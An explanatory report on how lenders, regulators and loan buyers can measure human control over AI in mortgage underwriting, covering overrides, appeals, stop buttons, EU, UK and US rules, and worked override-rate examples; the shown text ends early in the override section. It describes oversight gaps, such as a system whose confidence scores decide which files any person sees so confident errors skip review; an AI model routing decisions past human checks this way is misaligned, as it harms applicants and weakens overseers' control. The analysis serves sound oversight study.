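# Measuring human control of AI in mortgage lending: overriding, appealing, stopping, satisfaction and dependence

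## What does AI decide in a mortgage application, and where can people step in?

A mortgage is a loan to buy or refinance a home. If the borrower stops paying, the lender can take the home and sell it. Before lending, the lender has to judge whether the applicant can repay and whether the home is worth enough to cover the debt. Lenders call this judgement underwriting, and the employee who makes it an underwriter. Software has played a part in underwriting for decades. An automated underwriting system checks an application against the lender's credit policy and an estimate of risk, then returns a result of approve, refuse or refer to a person. The term "AI recommendation" refers to that result before any person acts on it.

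Human control of AI in mortgage lending means that people can change the system's results. An underwriter can overrule it, a rejected applicant can get a person to review the decision, and a manager can switch the system off. Ethics guidelines recommend this control, the law requires it to varying degrees, and lenders often claim to have it. The claim is hard to test because a lender can put a person at every stage of the process without that person changing any results.

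### One application from start to finish

Suppose a self-employed designer asks to borrow $240,000 towards a $300,000 house. Her first contact may well be with software. The lenders furthest along with AI use chatbots to guide buyers through the online form, according to WTOP News' *No Broker, No Bank, No Problem* (2026). Rocket Mortgage, a large American online lender, has described plans for a conversational platform that runs on several large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text). The loan officer who guides her through the process may also have an AI agent, which is a language model that can use other software to carry out a task of several steps. In July 2026 Sovereign Lending Group (2026), a Californian lender, announced agents for all its loan officers. They run on Anthropic's Claude and take over repetitive administrative work. In its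 press release, the company reports a 25% rise in productivity and expects each officer to close three times as many loans within 120 days. If the forecast came true, an officer working the same hours would have a third as much time per loan to notice problems in the file.

The lender next fetches the designer's credit record and her credit score, a number that a scoring company calculates from her history of borrowing and repaying. *Algorithms for All* (2023), an overview of AI in the American mortgage market, lists these companies among the users of machine learning. It also cites a study in which scores predicted default less well for minority and low-income applicants because their credit files differed. Nobody at the lender can change the score, but an underwriter can consider the credit history behind the score if the lender's policy allows it. The applicant can dispute a wrong entry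 with the company that holds the record.

Income is harder to establish for a self-employed applicant than for someone with a payslip. Univest Bank and Trust, a bank in the mid-Atlantic states, uses AI to extract and summarise figures from long tax returns. Its president of mortgage banking told WTOP News that a human obviously makes the decision, but that person may be relying on the AI's summary. If the software reads a profit of $68,000 as $86,000, the error will carry through every later calculation, and the underwriter will find it only by opening the return. Lenders also run fraud-detection models at about this point, and a false alarm can delay an application before anyone has judged the credit risk.

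Automated valuation models estimate the price of the house from land titles, past sales, market trends and local infrastructure. The estimate matters because it affects the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan divided by the value of the property. If the designer's house is valued at $300,000, her $240,000 loan gives a ratio of 80%. If the model values the house at $280,000, the ratio becomes 85.7%, which may mean a more expensive loan or a refusal although nothing about her has changed. *Mortgage Lenders Beware*, published by the London barristers' chambers 42BR, contains one borrower's account of challenging a valuation. At renewal, the lender's automated system had produced a ratio of 67%, based on a valuation that looked wrong by at least £25,000. Even this borrower, who was comfortable enough with disputes to write for a barristers' chambers, was tempted to accept the figure before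 making a formal challenge and hiring a surveyor. About £100 a month was at stake. This is a single anecdote, so it doesn't show how often borrowers challenge valuations.

All of this feeds the automated underwriting system. Many American lenders use Desktop Underwriter, which belongs to Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders. Its counterpart, Freddie Mac, has its own system. A lender that relies on either system can decide what to do with the result, within the loan buyer's rules, but cannot change the model. Its competitors use the same systems.

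The underwriter now has a recommendation and a file, and can accept the recommendation, ask for more documents, or override it, meaning that the final decision differs from the recommendation. MQube, a British software company, tested its own AI on nearly 1,000 complex cases that experienced underwriters had already decided, giving it the same information but not their decisions. The AI reached the same outcome 70% of the time, IFA Magazine reports. MQube's chief executive concludes that machines can now do much of an underwriter's work. But the test measured whether the AI agreed with underwriters, not whether either was correct, so it doesn't show which side was wrong in the other 300 or so cases.

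The last step is the notice telling the applicant the decision. Before a refused applicant can contest it, she needs to know the reasons and that software played a part in them. The law sets some of what the lender must tell her. A mistake in the tax return or the valuation may have entered four steps earlier, and a reason as general as "insufficient income" may not reveal it.

### Rules, scores and learned models

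"AI" in these accounts covers quite different software, and the differences affect how well a person can argue with it.

The simplest case is a fixed rule, such as refusing any application in which monthly debt payments exceed 45% of monthly income. An underwriter can read the rule, see that the applicant is at 46%, and ask whether a loan the applicant will pay off next month should count.

Statistical scoring replaces the yes-or-no rule with a weighted sum. A small invented example, in the common form of a logistic regression, estimates the probability $p$ that a borrower defaults:

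$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = -5 + 0.04\,D + 0.5\,M$$

Here $D$ is the percentage of income spent on debt and $M$ is the number of missed payments in the past two years. With $D = 40$ and no missed payments, $z = -3.4$ and $p$ is about 3.2%. One missed payment raises $z$ to $-2.9$ and $p$ to about 5.2%. If the lender refuses everyone above 5%, a person with the formula can see that the missed payment caused the refusal. The formula has no term for why the applicant missed it, such as the bank freezing her account by mistake, but an underwriter can take that into account.

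Machine learning lets the program find patterns in past loans that nobody specified in advance. A missed payment may count heavily with one pattern of income and hardly at all with another, and a model may contain thousands of such interactions, so no single weight explains the result. *Algorithms for All* calls scrutiny by people other than the developers difficult but not impossible. That seems fair, because a lender can add explanation tools, but the underwriter then has to trust the explanation as well as the model.

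The line between AI and older mortgage software is blurry. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) interprets the EU's legal definition of AI as broad enough to include simple logistic regression. Accounts of the older mortgage systems also differ. WTOP News describes the early versions, from more than 30 years ago, as checks of whether an application met certain criteria, while *Algorithms for All* describes complex, multivariate algorithms in use for over two decades, which sounds closer to scoring. In January 2026 Fannie Mae added machine-learning models to Desktop Underwriter, expecting them to assess an applicant's risk better. Underwriters who have learned from experience what affects that system's decisions may have to relearn some of it.

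In the examples from 2026, language models mostly talk to applicants and read, summarise and fetch documents. These tasks come before the credit decision, so the models can influence it without anyone calling them decision-makers.

### Recommending, deciding, and how common either is

A system recommends if nothing happens until a person acts on its result, and decides if the result takes effect unless a person steps in. The same software can do either, depending on how the lender sets up the work.

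Dark Matter Technologies (2026), which sells loan-processing software, takes a cautious approach. In February 2026 it gave lenders a way to connect their own AI agents to its platform, so that staff can ask about tasks or upcoming closings in ordinary language. A gateway checks each user's identity and permissions and logs every request. The company says that humans remain in control of lending decisions, but the log matters more than this assurance because lenders can use it later to reconstruct part of what happened to a file.

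In *Pavan Agarwal Is Testing How Much of a Mortgage Decision AI Can Make* (2026), a promotional Radar Online article with no independent check, Agarwal, chief executive of Sun West Mortgage Company, says that his AI system, AngelAi, can approve a borrower in anything from a few minutes to a few hours. He says its decision is final within the system, although a licensed institution still has to make the loan. A low confidence score at any stage sends the case to a person, and he adds that human review has shrunk as the system's confidence scores have risen. Because those scores determine which files a person sees, a mistake with a high confidence score goes through without human review.

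It is hard to say how many lenders work in one way or the other. Fannie Mae's *Artificial Intelligence and Mortgage Lending* (2023) reports that 30% of lenders had deployed AI or were trying it out, up from 27% in 2018. National Mortgage News' *Mortgage lenders take one step forward, two back in AI use* breaks this figure down, showing that trial or limited use rose from 13% to 22% while full deployment halved from 14% to 7%. For 2026, a survey that HousingWire produced with the software company DocMagic puts the share of lenders using or testing AI at two-thirds.

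AI use has very probably grown a good deal. PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026) describes agents moving deeper into the mortgage process, where they shorten applications and handle routine servicing (administering existing loans). Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a letter to lenders on apartment buildings rather than single homes, also describes AI as increasingly embedded in critical processes. But the jump from 30% to two-thirds comes from two different surveys, and Noah Kenney, a technology consultant interviewed by WTOP News, points out that Americans have no consistent definition of AI. "Using or testing" covers both a bank that summarises tax returns with AI and one that lets software approve loans. None of these surveys reports the figure needed to assess human control, which is the share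 of final decisions in which the AI recommendation took effect without anyone having examined it.

### Agency and oversight

Kowald and colleagues distinguish "human agency" from "human oversight", though people often use the terms interchangeably. Agency means that people should be in control of the important parts of their own lives, which includes being able to influence or question an automated decision. Oversight is narrower and means that someone watches the system, interprets what it does and can interfere. They treat oversight as one means of protecting agency. The borrower in the 42BR story exercised agency by hiring a surveyor. An underwriter who reopens the designer's tax return is exercising oversight, and the designer may never hear of it. A lender can be strong on one and weak on the other, for instance by having staff check every refusal while giving applicants nobody to call.

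The *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), a checklist from the European Commission's independent High-Level Expert Group on AI, describes three forms of human oversight. Human-in-the-loop means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle. In lending, an underwriter could change any recommendation before the lender sends its decision. Human-on-the-loop means that people can intervene while designing the system and can monitor its operation. For example, a risk manager could watch the weekly refusal figures and have the model adjusted without handling individual applications. Human-in-command means that people oversee the system's whole activity and decide when to use it, if at all. A credit committee could, for instance, decide not to use the software for self-employed applicants. Kowald and colleagues add human-out-of-the-loop, where nobody intervenes, and note that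 keeping a person in the loop is often impossible or undesirable.

The expert group's wording for human-in-the-loop requires only that a person be able to intervene. datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open-data portal, describes the arrangement more strictly, with the AI suggesting and a person validating or correcting before anything happens. A lender whose underwriters could open any file but never did would meet the European wording but not the Spanish one. MQube, whose underwriting AI runs on a platform used by several British building societies and lenders, expects underwriters to move towards monitoring outcomes, according to Mortgage Soup's *AI could shift mortgage underwriters from processors to auditors, analysis suggests*. If that happens, the difference between the two wordings will matter more, as underwriters' role will change from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop.

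A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 applications a month over 20 working days, or 500 a day. Its system recommends approving 7,000 and refusing 3,000 and, to keep the sums simple, refers none. Staff can change any recommendation before the decision goes out. In a month, they approve 210 applicants the system recommended refusing (low-side overrides) and refuse 140 it recommended approving (high-side overrides).

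| | Staff approve | Staff refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends approval | 6,860 | 140 | 7,000 |
| AI recommends refusal | 210 | 2,790 | 3,000 |
| Total | 7,070 | 2,930 | 10,000 |

Staff changed the outcome for 350 people. The 2,930 applicants refused by the end of the month (3,000 − 210 + 140) now have to act themselves if they want a different outcome. For 2,790 of them, the software and the staff agreed. The other 140 were refused by a person who overruled the software, so an offer to "have a human look at it" is less promising for them.

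### From a checklist to a measurement

In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group presented seven requirements for trustworthy AI in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), with human agency and oversight listed first. The draft had drawn more than 500 comments. Organisations tested an assessment list in the second half of 2019, and the group published the revised version, ALTAI, in July 2020.

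Its part on agency and oversight has eleven main questions, or nineteen with the follow-ups, according to *Human Agency and Oversight*, an online guide for practitioners. In the group's terms, the underwriter is an "end-user" and the applicant is a "subject". The organisation has to say whether both know that a result came from an algorithm, whether it has procedures to prevent end-users from relying too much on the system, whether the people in charge of oversight have had specific training, and whether there is a "stop button" or another safe way to abort an operation.

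The invented lender could answer yes to all of these questions because it held a training day, wrote a procedure and installed a switch. Its answers would be the same whether its staff caught nine bad recommendations in ten or none, and even if nobody had ever tried the switch. Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI* makes plain that the results rest on the organisation's own assessment. The expert group disclaims any guarantee and meant the list as a prompt for reflection. The list asks organisations to define risk metrics under safety, but has no similar question under oversight.

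A general list also fits some fields better than others. In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) applied ALTAI to a prototype that brakes a car when it detects a pedestrian. Several questions about agency made no sense for that system, and the driver had no procedure for aborting its split-second decision, so oversight fell to the developers. Borg and colleagues recommended versions of the list for particular domains. A version for mortgage lending would work well, since there is usually time for a person to intervene in the decision and the lender keeps a file.

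In *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, McCormack and Bendechache (2024) found many metrics for fairness, several of them built for loan decisions. They report that no metrics are available for human agency and oversight, accountability, or societal and environmental well-being. Their Google Scholar search returned 971 papers. Two researchers independently screened the titles, and the selected papers were then read in full. Tracing citations added 14 documents, and 63 publications contributed to the core findings.

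The mortgage lending case study lists three things for an assessor to evaluate under human agency and oversight. The first is human control, meaning how far the system lets people override or challenge its decisions or stop it. The second is satisfaction, both at the bank and among applicants. The third is society's dependence on the system, which goes beyond ALTAI's own questions on agency, as those deal with over-reliance and attachment in individual people. The case study gives no formula, threshold or worked example for any of the three.

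The finding of "no metrics available" is narrower than it sounds. McCormack and Bendechache use "metric" for a quantifiable standard that is typically calculated from interactions with an AI system. Actions such as overrides and self-reports of satisfaction don't fit that definition well, although McCormack and Bendechache do mention a proposal to score users' trust and satisfaction. Their search also required papers to match a word such as bias, fairness, trust, explainability, ethics, governance or transparency, and included no term for overriding, appeals or reliance. It could easily have missed work by psychologists on how people treat a machine's advice, or by credit researchers on loan officers' discretion. The review is therefore good evidence that assessors of trustworthy AI had no established measures of human control in 2024, but much weaker evidence that nobody knew how to measure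 the underlying behaviour.

Several works since ALTAI have made the concepts more precise. Kowald and colleagues, who drew on 20 publications for this requirement, suggest assessing it from the bottom up. An assessor can first test what staff know about AI, then check whether the system is understandable, then observe whether people are involved "reasonably and in an engaged manner". Agency comes last because it is probably the hardest to verify, and they suspect that its absence may be easier to establish than its presence. They offer no score for any level and expect evaluation to remain difficult. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) divides "human in the loop" into several set-ups that fail in different ways, and argues that they involve an unavoidable trade-off between responsibility and explainability.

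The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, has come closest to saying what a measurement would have to show. The EDPS (2025) calls oversight meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the system's decisions, and effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. The practical tool that followed in May 2026, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), was again a list of points to go through. But taken literally, the 2025 definitions require comparing decisions made with and without the person. The invented lender would have to find out how many of its 350 overrides improved the decision, how many made it worse, and how many of the 9,650 recommendations its staff left alone were bad.

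## What must people be able to do under the law and the loan buyers' rules?

Most rules on automated lending give people powers but don't set how well they must use them. For instance, an underwriter must be able to reverse a recommendation, but the rules don't set a minimum share of bad recommendations to reverse. The EDPS definitions come closer to setting a performance standard, but they don't bind mortgage lenders because the EDPS supervises EU institutions. An assessor can still test each power by trying to use it.

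As of December 2026, applicants in the EU and the United Kingdom can demand that a person intervene if software alone refused their application. American applicants have a right to the reasons for a refusal but no general federal right to have a person reconsider it. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on oversight, but they will not apply to credit for another year.

### The AI Act, from December 2027

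The EU's 2024 AI Act classifies AI systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness or set a credit score as high-risk. The duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027, largely because the technical standards detailing those duties were late.

The classification covers the automated underwriting system that judges the self-employed designer's ability to repay, but perhaps not all the tools that supply its inputs. The Act exempts systems for detecting financial fraud. A valuation model assesses a house rather than a person, so it probably falls outside the credit category too. Software that only extracts figures from a tax return may qualify for an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, as long as it doesn't profile the applicant. The designer could therefore be refused a loan because of a profit figure misread by software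 that the oversight rules don't cover.

Article 14 deals with design, and its duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system. The people overseeing the system must be able to do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- **Understand the system and interpret its output.** They need to know its capacities and limitations and be able to spot anomalies. An assessor could hand underwriters a set of files, some from groups for which the provider has documented weak performance, and ask which results they would distrust and why.
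- **Remain aware of automation bias**, the tendency to follow a system's advice when it is wrong. A training record or a quiz would show awareness. It wouldn't show resistance, since an underwriter can define automation bias correctly in the morning and accept an AI error in the afternoon.
- **Disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation.** The assessor can try this on every type of case. If the software locks refusals below a certain score, or only a regional manager can reverse them, the underwriter lacks the power for those files.
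- **Stop the system** with a button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act doesn't define a safe state for lending. A sensible reading is that no further automated decisions go out and that applications wait or move to staff.

Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively" while it is in use. An assessor could argue that a team that never catches an AI error fails this requirement, but the Act sets no catch rate or halt time that would settle the argument.

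Article 26 requires the deployer, here the lender, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority is fairly easy to check, because the lender's system records who can change a result and whose approval they need. Support is harder to check. Much of it is having enough time, and the Act sets no minimum. If the invented lender's 500 applications a day went to ten underwriters working seven hours each, they would have 8.4 minutes per file. That may be enough for a salaried applicant with a clean record, but it is surely too little to re-examine a long tax return.

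The lender must also suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and must inform the provider and the authorities. To test this, an assessor could ask which findings would trigger a suspension and who can order one outside office hours. The lender must keep the system's logs, generally for at least six months. An assessor can compare these with the staff's account.

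Under Article 27, a lender must assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses a credit-assessment system. The assessment must describe the oversight measures and what the lender will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints. A lender can describe all this accurately and still perform badly, so the document is best used as a list of commitments to check.

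When an adverse decision is based on a high-risk AI system's output, Article 86 gives the applicant a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a person made the final decision. Article 86 is outside the chapter that legislators postponed, but it depends on that chapter's classification of high-risk systems, so applicants probably can't rely on it before December 2027 either.

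### Older banking law already asks about results

The European Banking Authority, which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, compared the AI Act with banking and payments law in 2025. It found no significant contradictions, though it expected banks to need some effort to fit the two together. The two overlap a good deal. For example, the authority's guidelines on granting loans, in use since 2021, already call for banks that use automated models to have procedures for overrides and escalation.

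Article 172 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation is older than the AI Act and goes further. It requires banks that calculate their capital needs with their own risk ratings to document when staff may override a rating and who approved each override. The banks must then analyse how the loans with overridden ratings performed, including a breakdown by the person responsible.

Suppose an underwriter improved the ratings of 80 borrowers and six defaulted, when the model had predicted four. The bank would have to review that underwriter's record, although the difference could easily be due to chance. Such a review is much closer to the EDPS idea of oversight that improves outcomes than checking that an override button exists.

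Article 172 is a limited test of control over mortgage decisions because it concerns risk ratings, which may influence the approval of a loan without determining it. A bank can also observe the performance only of loans it made, so the analysis leaves out every applicant whom staff refused against the system's advice. And a bank can comply even if it finds that its overrides made the ratings worse.

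### When a European applicant can demand a person

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A lender may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. If the lender relies on contract or consent, the applicant must be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

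The legal requirements depend on whether software made the decision alone. European data protection authorities have advised since 2018 that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. An assessor can check the system's settings to see whether the reviewer has that authority, but needs records of when files were opened, what notes were made and which results were changed to find out whether the reviewer considered the data.

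The Court of Justice of the EU widened Article 22 in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had given a bank a score for an applicant, and the bank then refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have nobody to ask, because the bureau could say it made no decision and the bank could say it didn't know how the score was calculated.

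The Court set no percentage at which a lender counts as drawing strongly on a score, although the German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. Suppose the invented lender's recommendations came from an outside bureau. Staff refused 2,790 of the 3,000 applicants the bureau recommended refusing (93%) and 140 of the 7,000 it recommended approving (2%). The gap suggests heavy reliance but doesn't prove it, since staff might have refused many of the same people on the same facts without seeing the recommendation. A better test would have some underwriters decide before they see the bureau's result.

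In February 2025, in Dun and Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), the Court interpreted people's right under Article 15 of the GDPR to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the company responsible for the assessment must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Handing over a complex formula isn't enough. The Court suggested that the company could show how different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

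The small scoring formula from the previous section shows what such an explanation could look like. There, one missed payment raised an applicant's estimated default risk from 3.2% to 5.2%, just over the lender's limit of 5%. With the missed payment but with 38% of her income going on debt instead of 40%, it would be

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{2.98}} \approx 4.8\%.$$

She now knows that either a clean payment record or slightly lower debt would have got her under the limit, and that it's worth checking whether the missed payment is real. An assessor can test the explanation by entering the changed figures and seeing whether the recommendation changes. This test needs more care with a learned model, because the effect of a missed payment may depend on the rest of the file.

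If an underwriter gives the designer's file proper attention and refuses her a mortgage, software didn't take the decision alone, so Article 22 gives her no right to have a second person look at it. For other loans, the EU's new consumer credit directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing, even if a person makes the decision. They can obtain an explanation, give their view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

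But the directive excludes loans secured by a mortgage on a home. Unless national law goes further, someone borrowing €9,000 for a kitchen has a clearer right to a human review than someone borrowing €240,000 for the house. Mortgages fall under the 2014 Mortgage Credit Directive, which requires a lender that refuses an applicant to tell her without delay and, where applicable, to say that the decision was based on automated processing. The notice may help her use the GDPR, but the 2014 directive adds no right to a review.

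### The United Kingdom since February 2026

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then rewrote Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The replacement, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, took effect on 5 February 2026. Lenders may now automate significant decisions on most of the legal grounds for using personal data, whereas the old rule allowed only a few. The tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

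In return, a lender must tell people about significant decisions taken in this way and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The safeguards apply if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. When a lender judges whether involvement was meaningful, it must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The statute roughly follows what European regulators had already advised, but it sets no minimum time per file or minimum rate of disagreement.

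The phrase lets lenders either treat a decision as automated and provide the safeguards, or treat it as human and be ready to prove it. To prove it, a lender would need records showing that underwriters opened the documents behind the recommendation and sometimes reached a different result. Offering the safeguards to every refused applicant would be simpler, because the lender would not have to classify each file.

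### American law requires reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the American law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, generally give a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, however complex its model.

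Regulation B's official commentary specifies where the reasons for a refusal must come from when both software and a person assess the application. If the application fails at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score. If it passes and an underwriter then refuses it, they must come from the underwriter's assessment. If the score falls in a grey band and the underwriter refuses the application after further review, the reasons must come from both.

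An assessor could apply this to the 140 applicants whom the invented lender's staff refused against the system's advice. Their notices should give the underwriters' reasons. If the software filled in the notices from the model's weakest factors, some of the 140 received a wrong explanation. To check, the assessor needs only the notice, the log and the underwriter's note.

The duty to give reasons is of limited help to an applicant who wants to change the decision. The commentary allows a lender to name a factor without explaining how or why it hurt the applicant. For example, a lender can cite "length of residence" without saying how many years would have been enough. The EU Court's judgment in Dun and Bradstreet requires more explanation than this. The American act also does not require the lender to reconsider a refusal, even if the applicant shows that a stated reason is wrong.

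The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending, amended Regulation B in 2026. The main change removed liability for neutral practices that have unequal effects on protected groups. Lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit, so they need to know why a model refused someone, but they have one less legal incentive to check who is harmed by the model's errors.

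Banks also have guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from wrong or misused models. The 2011 version, known as SR 11-7, called for "effective challenge", in which objective, informed people examine a model critically and can bring about changes. In April 2026, federal bank regulators replaced it with revised guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI. The guidance isn't binding, and because it addresses banks, it doesn't cover independent lenders such as Rocket Mortgage. To check for effective challenge, an assessor could count how many of the reviewers' objections led to a change in the model or a limit on its use. This would measure control over the model as a whole rather than over a single loan decision, because an underwriter can't get the model changed in time for the applicant.

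*Wither AI* (Finkelstein, 2026) reports that the SAFE Act, the US federal law on licensing loan officers, doesn't require AI loan officers to hold a licence, but that other laws and regulators still call for a responsible person. But a person can be responsible for decisions without being able to control them. For example, a manager may have to answer for 10,000 decisions a month without the time or information to change any of them.

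### What the loan buyers demand

Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae can set rules for the independent lenders that bank guidance doesn't cover, because they buy those lenders' loans. According to Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders*, their AI rules now directly affect a lender's ability to sell its loans. Losing that ability may be a stronger threat than a fine to a lender that needs the money from each sale to make the next loan.

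National Mortgage Professional's *AI Governance in Mortgage Banking* traces the rules to a 2022 bulletin from the two companies' regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency. The bulletin told the companies how to manage AI risks such as bias, poor explainability and models that grow less accurate over time. The companies are now passing similar demands on to lenders.

Freddie Mac acted first with *Bulletin 2025-16* (2025), which announced a governance framework for the "development, deployment and oversight" of AI from 3 March 2026. The requirements are in Freddie Mac's guide for lenders, mainly in Section 1302.8. The announcement is a single paragraph and mentions neither human review nor stopping the AI. The guide requires lenders to show that "the mapping, measuring and managing of AI risks" is in place and works, as quoted by American Banker, and to monitor their tools for threats to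 data integrity. HousingWire adds that lenders must document roles, responsibilities and escalation paths, and that the rules also cover outside suppliers' tools for tasks such as fraud detection and document processing. This scope is broader than the AI Act's credit category and would include the software that reads the designer's tax return.

An assessor can test an escalation path with a pretend fault. The assessor tells an underwriter that the system has begun to refuse every applicant with foreign income, then tracks whom the report reaches and how long it takes. If the last person on the path can only email the supplier, the documented path gives the lender no control over the system.

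The framework's wording closely follows the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's standard also calls for ways to disengage or deactivate systems that behave contrary to their intended use.

Fannie Mae's letter of 8 April 2026 to lenders on single-family homes, which took effect on 6 August, has no provision on human review, overriding, appeals or switching a system off. The two-page letter requires lenders to have policies on developing, using and maintaining AI and on measuring and managing its risks. Lenders must communicate these policies to the relevant staff and base risk management on their own risk tolerance. A named owner must review the policies at least once a year, and the lender must hold its suppliers to standards at least as protective as its own.

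Fannie Mae requires lenders' policies to "incorporate the characteristics of trustworthy and ethical AI/ML", but doesn't list those characteristics. The European guidelines list human agency and oversight first. NIST's list includes safety, explainability and fairness but has no separate entry for human oversight, which NIST covers elsewhere in its framework. A lender could follow either list in good faith, so the phrase is weak evidence that Fannie Mae requires a person to check decisions.

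The letter's most testable requirement is that a lender promptly tell Fannie Mae, on request, what types of AI it uses, for what purpose and in what manner, and with which safeguards. An assessor could make a mock request and compare the answer with the software that staff have open. National Mortgage Professional's *The Real AI Deadline Isn't August 6* (2026), by a partner in a law firm, argues that lenders should prepare for the day when a loan buyer, regulator or claimant demands evidence that their governance worked. Preparing for that is sensible, but it goes beyond the wording of the April letter, which mainly requires a lender to show its policies and safeguards.

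Fannie Mae's *Servicing Policy Communications* records an update to the letter on 21 October 2026 and still describes it as a governance framework for AI in making and administering loans. The letter also requires lenders to follow Fannie Mae's *Information Security and Business Resiliency Supplement*, which now has a section on AI. The supplement renames AI "super intelligence" without changing the scope. Lenders must implement the new requirements in full by 18 January 2027.

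The September 2025 edition of the supplement already required lenders to test their plans for responding to cyber incidents every year, and to notify Fannie Mae of disruptions that could affect their business together. Such a test could help a lender practise working without its software. But the test starts from an attack, a data loss or an outage, and a model that refuses the wrong people while running without technical faults is none of these.

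Fannie Mae's purchasing rules affect the power to override more directly than its AI letter does. The company also buys loans that an underwriter has assessed without relying on Desktop Underwriter's approval, if the loans meet separate conditions. According to Fannie Mae's *Selling and Servicing Policy Archives*, a letter of 4 November 2026 revises these conditions, including minimum credit scores and financial reserves, for loans sold from 22 February 2027.

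Suppose the invented lender sells every loan to Fannie Mae, and only 900 of the 3,000 applicants recommended for refusal meet the manual conditions. Its staff could then approve at most 900 of them, even if they had good reasons to approve more. The remaining 2,100 would need a lender that keeps its loans or has another buyer. An assessor who tests only the override button would miss this limit.

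### The rules as tests

The table describes each rule as of December 2026. None of the rules sets a minimum catch rate, a share of appeals that must succeed or a maximum halt time. The evidence in the last column would show that the required ability exists and that people can use it, but how well they use it has to be measured separately.

| Rule | Ability or duty | Status in December 2026 | Evidence that would show compliance |
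|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers can understand, disregard, reverse and stop the system | Applies to credit from 2 December 2027 | Trial overrides on every type of file; interpretation exercises; a completed halt exercise |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Competent staff have authority and support; the lender can suspend use | From 2 December 2027 | Access rights, training results, time per file, named person and triggers for suspension |
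| EU AI Act, Article 27 | The lender assesses effects on rights and plans its oversight | From 2 December 2027 | A dated assessment that matches observed practice |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Applicants can learn the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably usable only from 2 December 2027 | Explanations checked against logs and files |
| Capital Requirements Regulation, Article 172 | Banks using their own ratings can trace overrides and analyse later loan performance | In force | Override register with reasons, names and results by person |
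| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Applicants can get an explanation and, for most permitted automated decisions, human intervention | In force since 2018 | Test requests; changed inputs that reproduce the explanation; a reviewer able to reverse the result |
| Consumer credit directive | Borrowers can request human review if automated processing was involved | In force since 20 November 2026; excludes mortgages | For other loans, records of explanations and reviews |
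| Mortgage Credit Directive | Refused applicants learn of the refusal and any automated basis for it | In force | Notices compared with the decision log |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Applicants can make representations, get human intervention and contest automated decisions | In force since 5 February 2026 | Test requests; for decisions classed as human, proof of meaningful involvement |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Refused applicants can learn the specific principal reasons | In force; amended in 2026 | Reasons that match the score, the underwriter's note, or both |
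| US model-risk guidance | Reviewers can challenge a bank's model and bring about changes | Revised April 2026; not binding | Objections traced to model changes or limits on use |
| Freddie Mac, Section 1302.8 | Staff can follow documented roles and escalation paths | In force since 3 March 2026 | A pretend fault followed to someone with power to act |
| Fannie Mae, AI letter | The lender can govern its AI and disclose its uses and safeguards | In force since 6 August 2026; updated 21 October | Annual review, supplier terms and an answer to a mock request |
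| Fannie Mae, security supplement | The lender can meet the new AI governance and resilience requirements | Full implementation due 18 January 2027 | Each requirement matched to a working control and a test record |

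## How is overriding measured, and what does an override rate show?

An override rate is the share of AI recommendations that people change. A lender can calculate it from the decision log in minutes, which makes it the easiest evidence of human control to produce. The invented lender's month gives three rates:

$$\text{low-side rate} = \frac{\text{recommended refusals that staff approved}}{\text{all recommended refusals}} = \frac{210}{3{,}000} = 7\%$$

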